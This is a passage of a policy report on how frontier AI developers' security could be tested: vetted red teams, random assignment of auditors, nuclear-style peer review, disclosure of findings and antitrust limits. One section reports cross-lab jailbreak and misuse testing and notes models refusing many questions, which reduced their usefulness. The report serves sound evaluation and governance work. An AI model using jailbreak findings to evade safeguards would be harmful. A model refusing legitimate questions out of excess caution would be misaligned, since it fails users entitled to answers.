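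Supporters of an industry scheme argue that industry has better access to expertise than government does. This is true for clusters and weights, which developers' own engineers understand best, and industry can usually pay more. It is much less true for espionage. RAND's SL4 calls for testers with experience of intelligence agencies, so industry would have to hire people trained by governments, who could not bring their former employer's tools or current secrets. The engineers who know most about protecting weights work for the companies under test or for rivals, which could lend staff.

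A mixed arrangement is probably best. Commercial firms could run most tests, and a few permanent staff at the organising body could choose the firms and judge their work. Government specialists would join for the scenarios that need them, if developers agreed.

### How finance vets its testers

CREST, whose examinations British testers must pass, also vets their employers by reviewing a security company's procedures before admitting it as a member. In finance, an industry body therefore already does much of the vetting. But CREST's members are the security companies, not the banks they test, and a public authority decides how much weight to give its certificates.

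An AI scheme could accept the same certificates immediately and add an examination on training clusters later. A certificate shows that a tester is competent and understands the law. It gives little evidence of whether the tester could match a foreign intelligence service, and it doesn't remove the temptation to please a client.

Singapore has gone further in letting the industry write the rules. A working group of ten banks and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, drew up the current guidelines for the Association of Banks in Singapore. Citibank and the local bank UOB led the project. The 58-page manual covers everything from choosing targets to cleaning up afterwards. Its detail suggests that an industry association can write technical rules well.

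However, the regulator was involved from the beginning. MAS's managing director announced the plan for red-team guidelines, among other measures, in a speech at the 2017 Singapore FinTech Festival (Menon 2017, *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0*). MAS would establish the guidelines in partnership with the association, OpenGov Asia reported, and already required important financial institutions to have outsiders test their defences. When the first version came out, finews.asia described it as the association's work "with support from" MAS, whose chief cyber security officer publicly endorsed the method.

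MAS then endorsed the practice in its 2021 guidelines on technology risk, which state that financial institutions should carry out simulated attacks, according to Kroll's *Demystifying the MAS’ 2021 Technology Risk Management Guidelines*. JD Supra calls the guidelines a framework of best practices, but a bank has good reason to follow its own supervisor's advice. MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore have continued to work together, setting up a joint taskforce in July 2026 on AI-driven threats to the financial sector.

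The association's manual gives the tested firm far more freedom than CBEST does. The firm chooses its own tester and may even use its own staff, although the manual recommends impartial people. The manual advises firms to look for accreditation but not to reject a tester merely for lacking a particular certificate, because accrediting bodies tend to be regional. References can come from the tester itself. Senior management approves the final report, and the manual says only that it "may be prudent" to tell regulators about the exercise in advance. No outside body has to approve the scope or accept the result. Singapore is therefore a good precedent for an industry writing a testing manual with a regulator involved, but not for an industry body overseeing the tests.

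### When the tested company chooses and pays

The best evidence of what happens when companies choose and pay their own examiners comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year, measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

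This system already had sensible safeguards. Auditors needed certified staff, had to requalify every two years and could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Those who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But the regulator, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. Doing one properly at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

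The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which the researchers randomly moved to a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit;
- independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, known as back-checks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
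- in the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard, often by placing it just below the limit. These false reports were 80 percent less likely under the new system. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from different incentives rather than greater competence.

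The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary), and all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings that met the standard hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It rarely took severe action against plants just over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit.

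The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who faces back-checks still benefits from a reputation for leniency if plants do the hiring. Without back-checks, an auditor might take the higher pay and do no better work.

More checking isn't enough by itself. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), another report on the project by the same researchers, describes a separate trial that increased government inspections from about two to four a year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps between an inspection and a penalty.

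### What carries over to security testing

The conflict of interest carries over most clearly to security testing, and it isn't limited to small auditors in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Security firms also depend on repeat contracts, and a red team that embarrasses a developer may not be hired again.

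Random assignment and central payment would be simple to copy. The organising body could keep a list of approved firms, remove any with a conflict of interest, draw one at random and pay it from a fund to which all developers contribute. Even with only three or four firms on the list, a developer couldn't dismiss the one that was hardest on it. A red team takes much longer than a pollution auditor to learn its client's systems, so it would make sense to assign it for more than one test. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work of this kind. The fee should cover a serious attempt, since a cheap test will probably be superficial.

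The fund wouldn't protect the testers if the developers controlled the body that ran it. In Gujarat the researchers assigned the auditors, and they had no reason to favour lenient ones.

Back-checks are much harder to copy for red teaming. Two people who measure the same chimney a week apart should get similar results, but two red teams that attack the same developer may take entirely different routes, and the second will face defenders who have learned from the first. If a team fails to reach the weights, the defences may be good or the team may be poor. There is no true reading to compare with its report, so there is no obvious way to pay for accuracy. A bonus for each flaw would encourage teams to list trivial ones, and a bonus for reaching the weights could encourage recklessness.

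Partial substitutes are available. The red team keeps a log of its actions, and a second firm could review it for signs of a half-hearted attempt. The organising body would have to guard the log, because anyone who had it could repeat the attack. A second team could also start from the same employee account and retry one part of the test.

Another possibility is to plant a few weaknesses and see whether the testers report them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. This would be risky on a developer's live network, because a real intruder might find the weakness first. The control team could reduce the danger by planting harmless clues instead, such as fake passwords that open nothing and raise an alarm when used.

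The drop in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. Plants cleaned up because honest reports went to a regulator that could close the plants. Honest reports on AI developers would still be useful, but developers might not fix the problems if nobody could penalise them for ignoring the reports.

### Who counts as an independent assessor

The Accord's six signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These auditors are meant to look at safety controls, and the published commitments do not require a simulated attack. But whatever "external" and "independent" come to mean under the Accord could also become the default for security tests.

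In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) complains that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A developer might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks.

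The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Stricter qualifications would probably bring such firms more work, which is a reason to be careful with Desai's remedies, but the gap itself seems real. The White House list of commitments that Stan reproduces just says "Hire an external auditor".

The remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, published methods and independent review of the assessor's work. Desai also points out that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. This is especially true of threat-led tests, since an excellent auditor of company procedures may not know how to break into a cluster.

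These remedies would be useful, but a developer could adopt them all and still choose and pay its own assessor. Gujarat's auditors also had formal qualifications and limits on how long they could serve one client. A definition for threat-led tests should therefore cover how the assessor is appointed as well as who can be one. The organising body would choose and pay the red team, which could report to that body without the developer's approval. A firm that had designed or sold the defences being tested could not supply the red team.

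Banning testing firms from all other business with developers would do more to prevent conflicts of interest, but it might exclude most of the firms with the necessary skills, since large security companies sell to many technology companies. A more workable rule would bar a firm from other work for the developer it tests for a year or two before and after the test, and require it to disclose its contracts with that developer's rivals.

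## Peer review between developers

Developers could have their engineers review other developers' security directly, instead of lending them to a red team. American nuclear power companies have inspected each other for more than 40 years, and their experience gives a good idea of when such reviews are strict.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police standards of its own. That December, the companies running American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), checks that plants obey the law, while INPO holds them to standards that often go further.

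According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously. Dues from its 22 members supply most of its budget of about $110 million a year, and the members' chief executives fill most of the seats on its board. The founders had considered outside directors, but a board of outsiders seemed likely to lack authority with the industry (Taylor and Wolak, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, 2012).

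Operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. INPO runs WANO's regional centre in Atlanta, and the two bodies share a set of standards. American plants have a full WANO peer review, then an INPO visit about two years later, and then the cycle repeats.

### A plant visit from start to finish

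A WANO review team usually has 18 to 25 members. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO's teams of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan from member companies for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other plants for that one inspection, and none of them could work for the company under review. Each inspector took part in four or five inspections a year, so the team could compare the plant with many others.

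An INPO inspection took five or six weeks. The team spent the first two weeks studying data the plant had sent in advance, then two weeks on site watching people work. It looked at operations, maintenance, engineering and habits across departments, such as how staff deal with mistakes. It also watched control-room crews handle emergencies on a simulator, the part of a visit most like a simulated attack. The inspectors then took a week to write the report and sometimes another to go through it with INPO's president.

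INPO has since varied the routine. USA Communications' *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a pilot in which the team spent one week at the Prairie Island plant and a second in Atlanta reviewing its material. A smaller group returned in the third week to confirm the findings. For visits between WANO reviews, INPO now starts with a basic team of four and adds people if a plant's performance raises concern.

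At the end, INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The team presents its results to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting, and often shares hunches it can't yet support with data. The written report goes to the chief executive and the plant's managers, who must say how they will fix each problem. INPO follows up on the fixes. It also posts lessons for other plants on a private website, without naming the plant they came from.

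INPO at first sent its reports to every member, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees, who wrote the first in-depth account of how American nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island (*Hostages of Each Other*, 1994), read dozens of these early reports and observed that INPO was "pulling their punches" because chief executives were nervous about what the reports might lead to (quoted in Taylor and Wolak). INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Its chief executive told the oil spill commission in 2010 that discussions became more candid as a result. Developers who plan to circulate reviews among themselves should expect reviewers to hold back in the same way.

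### Why companies act on the findings

The title of Rees's book echoes a speech by the head of Detroit Edison, who told fellow chief executives that each licence holder was "a hostage of every other licensee". Another bad accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant, and there were other ways to make electricity. The commentator Devanney argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, in effect made the plants one another's insurers, so a careless company also put the other companies' money at risk.

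INPO uses this shared fear at a yearly conference, where its president meets privately with the chief executives and shows them every site's grade. In 2011, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a company with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. No site had received a 5, the grade that leads to a shutdown, since the late 1980s. One chief executive told Rees that seeing the numbers "hits you right between the eyeballs" and called the method "management by embarrassment". Executives whose sites have good grades often offer to lend staff to those whose sites have bad ones.

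Top grades also lower a site's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the plants' owners jointly own. No company had tried leaving INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight, and the commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling the company's cover.

INPO's formal penalties are mild by comparison. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive speaks to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and may finally suspend its membership. Closing a plant is up to the regulator, the NRC. If a company fails to report a violation of federal rules, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of it.

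The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO relied on that power. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems there, including employees asleep on the job. Repeat inspections, a stern letter and a private meeting with the owner's executives did not produce the changes INPO wanted. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned the plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. Years of peer pressure had achieved little until the company had a closed plant and needed the regulator's permission to reopen it, though people in the industry remember the episode as the moment INPO proved its power.

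In the United States, a developer needs no federal licence to train or run an AI model, so no regulator could back up peer reviewers by withdrawing the licence of a developer that ignored a bad review.

### How much INPO has achieved

American nuclear plants produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91 percent in 2010. Research that Taylor and Wolak cite found that unplanned shutdowns also became less likely after Three Mile Island, and that the plants that had been most prone to them improved the most. This is consistent with INPO putting pressure on the worst performers, but those plants also had the most room to improve.

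Taylor and Wolak consider INPO a major reason for the progress, but they describe several other changes from the same decades. The NRC changed its oversight, and a joint research institute developed standard safety guidelines. The number of companies operating plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25, which spread the methods of the bigger ones. New pricing rules and electricity markets also rewarded owners for keeping their plants running. INPO's contribution is very hard to separate from the rest because every operator joined, leaving no American plants outside it for comparison. The evidence is therefore weaker than that from the randomised experiment on auditors in Gujarat.

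INPO has also missed serious problems. In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The NRC was also at fault. Its inspectors had drafted an emergency shutdown order the previous autumn, but senior officials held off on issuing it, partly to spare the owner the cost.

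Lochbaum (2008), a critic of American nuclear regulation, uses Davis-Besse and long shutdowns at several other plants to argue that INPO "has failed repeatedly". INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the legal minimum must already have fallen below INPO's standards without INPO stopping the decline. This is a fair test, but it counts only failures, since a plant whose decline INPO stopped in time would not appear on the list. Lochbaum also accepts that plants were performing better than in the past and gives industry part of the credit.

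INPO probably made nuclear plants safer, but a plant could still get worse for years despite regular visits. AI developers would have more trouble discovering such lapses. Bad maintenance eventually causes a leak or an unplanned shutdown, and reviewers then learn that they missed something. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so reviewers who approved weak defences might never learn of their mistake.

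### Why AI developers are a harder case

Ellis, INPO's former chief executive, has doubts about copying the model elsewhere. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) lists what set the industry apart: a single crisis that changed the whole industry, regional companies that competed less, almost identical technology and no trade secrets to protect. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and they guard their methods closely. No single theft has yet alarmed them all as Three Mile Island alarmed the utilities.

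Developers may also have less to fear from one another's failures than nuclear operators do. Taylor and Wolak compare nuclear power with finance, where firms did much less to restrain each other before the 2008 crisis. People regard banks as essential, which limits how much one bank's recklessness hurts the others. AI developers are probably closer to banks in this respect. The theft of a model would embarrass the whole industry, but the victim's customers might also move to a competitor.

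Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation, and conclude that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI because developers have the expertise and resources. They make five recommendations to industry bodies, including the FMF, and two to national regulators. The advice to regulators fits the nuclear experience, in which INPO worked best alongside a government agency. However, their case is about safety in general, and sharing is riskier in security because an account of how one developer guards its weights helps thieves as well as other developers.

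Reviewers may be less impartial when their employer has a stake in the result. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve technical data on its behalf, and *Changing Business as Usual* praised this in 2011 as a way for government and industry to share experts. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that the arrangement created conflicts of interest. Reviewers from other AI developers could have a different conflict of interest, because they would be judging a competitor's work.

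### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, two competing developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, in what OpenAI (2025) called a first-of-its-kind exercise. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

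The Claude models did well at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. Both scored perfectly on a test of guarding a password, as did OpenAI's o3. The Claude models were generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful. Anthropic's tests found that OpenAI's models could improve, for instance by helping less readily with misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 more open to misuse than models that reason before answering.

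The exercise also showed how a reviewer's own background can distort a review. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had developed to make its own models fail. Claude did well, but it may have had other weaknesses that these conversations didn't test. In one of the jailbreak tests, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. OpenAI disclosed both problems and warned against sweeping conclusions. Reviewers of a competitor's security might look mainly for the weaknesses they know from their own systems, and they might not always be so careful to correct errors that make the competitor look bad.

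Like CAISI's evaluations, the exercise tested the companies' models, not their defences. Even the password test involved a secret in a model's instructions, not a file on a protected server. The companies also risked little by taking part, because most of what they examined was already available to paying customers.

Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic were tense at the time. That same month, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The companies published their results anyway, which is encouraging. But a developer that objects to how a competitor uses its public product will be very reluctant to let that competitor inspect its server rooms.

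### An illustrative example of strict and lenient review

Suppose two developers, A and B, review each other's security every year, and each can be strict or lenient. The numbers below are hypothetical.

A lenient review changes neither developer's score. In a strict review, the developer under review loses 10 points through repairs, delays and embarrassment. Each developer also gains 2 points because the review makes a theft less likely, and a theft from either would damage trust in both. The reviewer gains 1 more point because the repairs slow down a competitor. A strict reviewer therefore gains 3 points overall, and the developer under review loses 8.

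| | B is strict | B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A loses 5, B loses 5 | A gains 3, B loses 8 |
| A is lenient | A loses 8, B gains 3 | Both stay at 0 |

If the developers reviewed each other only once, both would be strict. Whatever B does, A ends up 3 points better off by being strict. Annual reviews change this, because B can retaliate. A gains 3 points by being strict this year but loses at least 5 next year if B responds in kind. Both do better by going easy on each other, and they can settle into this without ever discussing it. The leniency would be bad for the people whom a stolen model might harm, but neither developer counts their losses.

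Shared liability can reverse the result. Suppose a theft would hurt both developers so badly that each strict review is worth 6 points to each of them instead of 2. Two strict reviews then leave each developer 3 points better off than two lenient ones, so B's threat to be strict next year no longer deters A from being strict now. With these costs, the result reverses once a strict review is worth more than 4.5 points to each developer. Three Mile Island and the liability law probably had a similar effect on the nuclear companies.

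Rivalry can also lead reviewers to exaggerate. If A describes a minor flaw in B's defences as a grave one, B still loses 10 points from the delay, but nobody becomes safer. Suppose the delay sends A customers worth 4 points. A then gains from an unfair review, unless B can do the same next year, which would leave each with a net loss of 6 points. Fear of retaliation therefore discourages unfair reviews as well as strict ones. Unfair reviews are most likely when B cannot retaliate, or when both are about to launch competing models and care more about this month's customers than next year's review.

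### Which remedies would help

Rotating reviewers makes retaliation harder. If the FMF's six members drew reviewers at random each year, B would have a one in five chance of reviewing A the next year. A's expected loss from B's retaliation would fall from 8 points to 1.6, less than the 3 points A gains by being strict. B's managers might still hold a grudge until B was drawn to review A. Because retaliation is harder, rotation also makes it safer for reviewers to exaggerate, so it needs to be combined with some check on the findings.

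A mixed team provides part of that check. If staff from three developers had to agree on a finding, one company couldn't easily invent or bury it, and the developer under review would have trouble knowing whom to punish. But all three might benefit from slowing that developer down. A mixed team also shows the developer's defences to more of its competitors.

An independent leader could make the final decision on the findings. Ellis lists having a chief executive from outside the industry as one of INPO's strengths. INPO also matches industry salaries, so it can keep inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect. Matching salaries would be expensive in AI, but a leader without expert staff would have to believe whatever the borrowed engineers said. Those engineers might later want to work for the developer under review, which gives them another reason to be lenient.

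Outside checks of peer reviews would catch exaggeration more easily than leniency. If reviewers report that an ordinary employee can reach the weights, a commercial security firm can try the same route. The firm has no finding to test when the reviewers overlook a weakness or keep quiet about it. A later threat-led test could reveal some of those omissions. For example, if peers had praised a developer's monitoring but a red team then copied out a dummy file the size of the weights without being noticed, the organising body could ask the peers what they had examined.

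The most promising combination is probably random rotation to reduce leniency, an independent leader to decide the findings, and back-checks on any finding the developer disputes. Each would work better if the industry had more developers and qualified reviewers.

### Letting a competitor see the way in

None of those remedies resolves the hardest objection to peer review, which is that the reviewers work for a competitor. A good security review finds the easiest route to the weights, and the reviewers would return to their jobs knowing it. They would also see unrelated details, such as the size of a new training cluster, that might reveal the developer's plans, and even an honest engineer would remember a clever design.

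Other industries have faced a milder form of this problem. When the oil spill commission proposed a body like INPO for offshore drilling, the head of the federal drilling regulator warned that companies might resist inspections that revealed proprietary technology. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the commission that "safety is not proprietary", and that is true of many safety practices. A developer's security arrangements are more sensitive, because they protect its most valuable secrets, and knowing how those secrets are protected makes them easier to steal. A foreign intelligence service could also try to recruit the reviewers, or steal their notes from a company with weaker defences than the one they reviewed.

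INPO sees the experience that borrowed staff take home as a benefit of its system, but among AI developers it would be a danger. Contracts could forbid reviewers from using what they learned and keep them off competing projects for about a year. However, few leading engineers would want to spend that long away from the work they do best, and their employers would be reluctant to spare them.

A developer could also require reviewers to read everything on its own premises and take no copies, but a reviewer could still remember a design and describe it to colleagues. Competition law may also limit what the companies can tell each other.

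Dividing up the work would limit what any one competitor learned. One reviewer might study how staff get access to the weights, another the buildings and a third the network, while only the independent leader would see all the findings. But attackers often combine several small weaknesses, and a reviewer who sees only one of them may judge it harmless. The leader would therefore need enough technical skill to notice how the weaknesses could be combined.

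Developers could instead repair the weaknesses before any competitor saw the report. The organising body's own staff and an outside red team would find how an attacker could reach the model weights, and peers would later judge whether the repair was good enough. By then the most dangerous information would be out of date. This works well for weaknesses a developer can fix in days, such as a forgotten server or a carelessly granted permission, but badly for a flaw in the design of a data centre.

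The safest way to use competitors' engineers may be to ask for their advice before the test and give them no access to the developer's systems. They could tell the red team which attacks would worry them most at their own companies, and the red team could try those attacks on the developer being tested. The engineers would learn nothing about that developer, but they would have to trust the red team with a list of their own employers' weak points.

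## Who sees the findings

The red team's report lists the accounts, servers and steps that led to the model weights. A thief who got hold of it could skip months of preparation. But if only the tested developer reads it, customers, governments and other developers have only that company's word that the test went well.

### What each reader needs

Very few people need the whole report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of developers' safety and security. The company's board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version. Other employees and government bodies might get a lightly redacted version, and the public a summary. For a threat-led test, even the board's copy could leave out details such as server addresses, which directors don't need when deciding whether to pay for repairs.

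| Reader | What they have to decide | What they could safely receive |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | How to repair each weakness | Everything; engineers outside the team see only the part they are fixing |
| Board | Whether to fund repairs or delay a project | How far the attackers got, the likely harm, the cost and the deadline, without technical details |
| Organising body | Whether the scope, the attack and the repairs were good enough | The full report and attack log, for two or three named staff |
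| Other members | Whether they have the same weakness | The general lesson, after the tested developer has made its repair |
| Government | Whether a foreign service could take the weights; whether to buy the product | A classified briefing for security officials, a summary for buyers |
| Public | Whether to trust the developer | What the testers tried, the broad outcome and whether repairs are finished |

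The organising body is the reader that most needs the full findings, because its staff couldn't tell from a summary whether an attack was serious or half-hearted.

### Four ways to report the same result

Suppose a red team steals a contractor's login and reaches a backup server that holds an old copy of the weights. Over a weekend the testers copy out a dummy file of the same size, and nobody notices until Monday.

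The raw findings would include the contractor's account name, the server's address and the transfer speed that did not set off an alarm. The developer's engineers need these details, but anyone else could use them to repeat the attack. Even after the developer fixes the weaknesses, the details would reveal a lot about how its network is set up.

As an anonymised lesson, the same result becomes advice to check whether backups have weaker protection than the originals and whether slow weekend transfers raise an alarm. Other developers could act on that the same day. But it wouldn't help a customer choose between developers, and members might still guess which developer it came from.

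A graded result, say 2 out of 5 for protecting weights, would let customers compare developers and put pressure on the weakest. It would also show thieves which developers to target first. Developers would fight harder over the scope of a test if a poor grade could cost them sales, and grades from different red teams might not be comparable. The nuclear industry's inspectors show their grades to chief executives in private, which keeps much of the pressure but doesn't inform outsiders.

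The safest thing to publish is a bare attestation, in which the organising body confirms only that a test took place under its rules. Readers can then tell which developers took the test and which refused, but not how good each developer's defences are if every developer that finishes receives the same certificate.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much information the certificate leaves out. Suppose outsiders think a developer is as likely to have strong defences as weak ones, and that a competent red team reaches the weights in 90 percent of tests on weak defences and 30 percent of tests on strong ones. If the public learns only that the test happened, the chance that the defences are strong stays at 50 percent. If the public also learns that the testers failed to reach the weights, that chance rises to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05), or about 88 percent. If the public learns that they succeeded,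 the chance falls to 25 percent.

The best compromise is probably an attestation with a short factual summary. The summary would list the dates, the testing firm, the kinds of attack tried and left out, any help the testers received, and whether they reached their goal. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish its own summary if the auditor attests that it is fair, and that an arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. They also want reports to include where a company denied access, which would stop a developer from presenting a narrow test as a complete one.

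The timing of publication can also reveal secrets. If the body waited for repairs before publishing, a long delay would suggest that a developer still had an open weakness. The body could instead publish every member's attestation on a fixed date and add the outcome later, though a missing outcome would still be a hint. Some hints seem unavoidable, because a flaw in a data centre's design might take a year to fix.

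### One archive of everyone's weaknesses

An organising body that kept every report would hold information on how to reach the model weights of all its members. A single break-in could give a foreign intelligence service what would otherwise take a separate operation against each developer. A small non-profit may also be easier to break into than the companies it tests.

In January 2024, for example, an intruder got into an online system in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) collected security plans and vulnerability assessments from high-risk chemical sites. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken anything, but warned the sites that the intruder might have.

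The simplest protection is to keep the report on the developer's premises and let the organising body's staff read it there. Brundage and colleagues describe similar arrangements for auditors, such as working on site or on monitored devices supplied by the company. They also mention the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members may read confidential material but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

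A developer that holds the only copy of the report could quietly change it. To detect any change, the organising body could keep a digital fingerprint of the report, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the file. Changing a single word would produce a different fingerprint, but nobody could reconstruct the report from the fingerprint. The fingerprint wouldn't help if the developer lost or deleted the file.

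Keeping records only briefly limits how much a thief can find at any one time. The body could delete the attack log once it had accepted the repairs, and keep only the lesson and the attestation. But nobody could later check whether the testers had overlooked something, or compare the attack in detail with the next year's. A company also can't lawfully destroy relevant documents once it expects a lawsuit, so the body would need to delete logs on a fixed schedule and stop when a dispute arose.

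With split custody, no single organisation can open the report. The developer encrypts the file and divides the key among three holders, such as itself, the organising body and an independent trustee, so that any two can recover it. This method is called secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives the three holders the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key. One point doesn't, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. Real systems use the same principle with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around after a fixed value.

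The organising body and the trustee could then open the report together if the developer refused to cooperate. But split custody protects the file only while it is closed. The red team's laptops, the emails about repairs and the notes of anyone who has read the report may contain the same information. A commercial firm that tests several developers would also build an archive, so the testers' contracts need the same limits on storage and retention.

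### What competitors may tell each other

American competition law doesn't forbid rivals from discussing security. The main federal statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright but judge most other cooperation by its likely effects. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, because such information is usually technical and doesn't involve prices or output.

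Developers could usually safely share a lesson about weak backups. A full report is riskier because it may mention the size of a new cluster, a launch date or a large customer. Competitors could use such details to coordinate their plans, so the organising body's staff should remove these details before any other member reads the findings. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its sharing channel to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but that channel wasn't built for test reports.

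Joint security standards are usually lawful too, if members don't use them to hurt a rival. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers lost a case over this at the Supreme Court in 1982. Officials of a company that dominated the market for a boiler safety device also served on one of the society's committees. They helped produce a letter on the society's letterhead suggesting that a device made by Hydrolevel, a smaller competitor, didn't meet the society's code. The Court held the society itself liable, although the people responsible were volunteers. An AI body whose peer reviewers exaggerated a competitor's weaknesses could face a similar claim.

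Excluding a developer is riskier still when it can't do business without the body's approval. Being expelled from a discussion group does a company little harm, but if customers and insurers all demanded the body's attestation, a developer without one might lose much of its market and sue. The risk would be greater if Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as members, agreed to refuse cloud services to any developer that failed the testing. That could be an illegal boycott even if they acted for good reasons. Written criteria, open membership and an appeal to someone outside the industry would make exclusion easier to defend. An agreement to delay model launches until everyone had passed would need especially careful legal advice because it would directly limit what the companies sold.

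### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from federal antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" for a cybersecurity purpose. Indicators include technical signs of an attack, security vulnerabilities and methods of getting past a security control. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. Giving such information to the federal government doesn't waive a company's trade-secret protection or legal privilege.

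The Act would probably cover much of a red team's technical work, so a developer could tell others which flaw the testers used and how to block it. It is less likely to cover a grade, a judgment about a company's management or a finding that guards let a stranger into the building. It expressly does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges about future competitive plans, so it wouldn't protect a collective decision to punish a developer.

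A new scheme also can't count on the Act staying in force. Its original term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed for about six weeks before Congress revived it. A further extension ran only until 30 September 2026. It is unclear whether Congress has renewed it since, so it may not cover what developers share today. Information they shared while it was in force remains protected. If the Act has lapsed, sharing security information is still lawful in most cases, but companies no longer have an explicit exemption to rely on.

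### Immunity through the Defense Production Act

Alternatively, Thomas (2026) suggests in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The developers could then form an industry body without antitrust liability before Congress passes a law to create one. Thomas still considers legislation essential for the full scheme, including a permanent antitrust exception for safety coordination.

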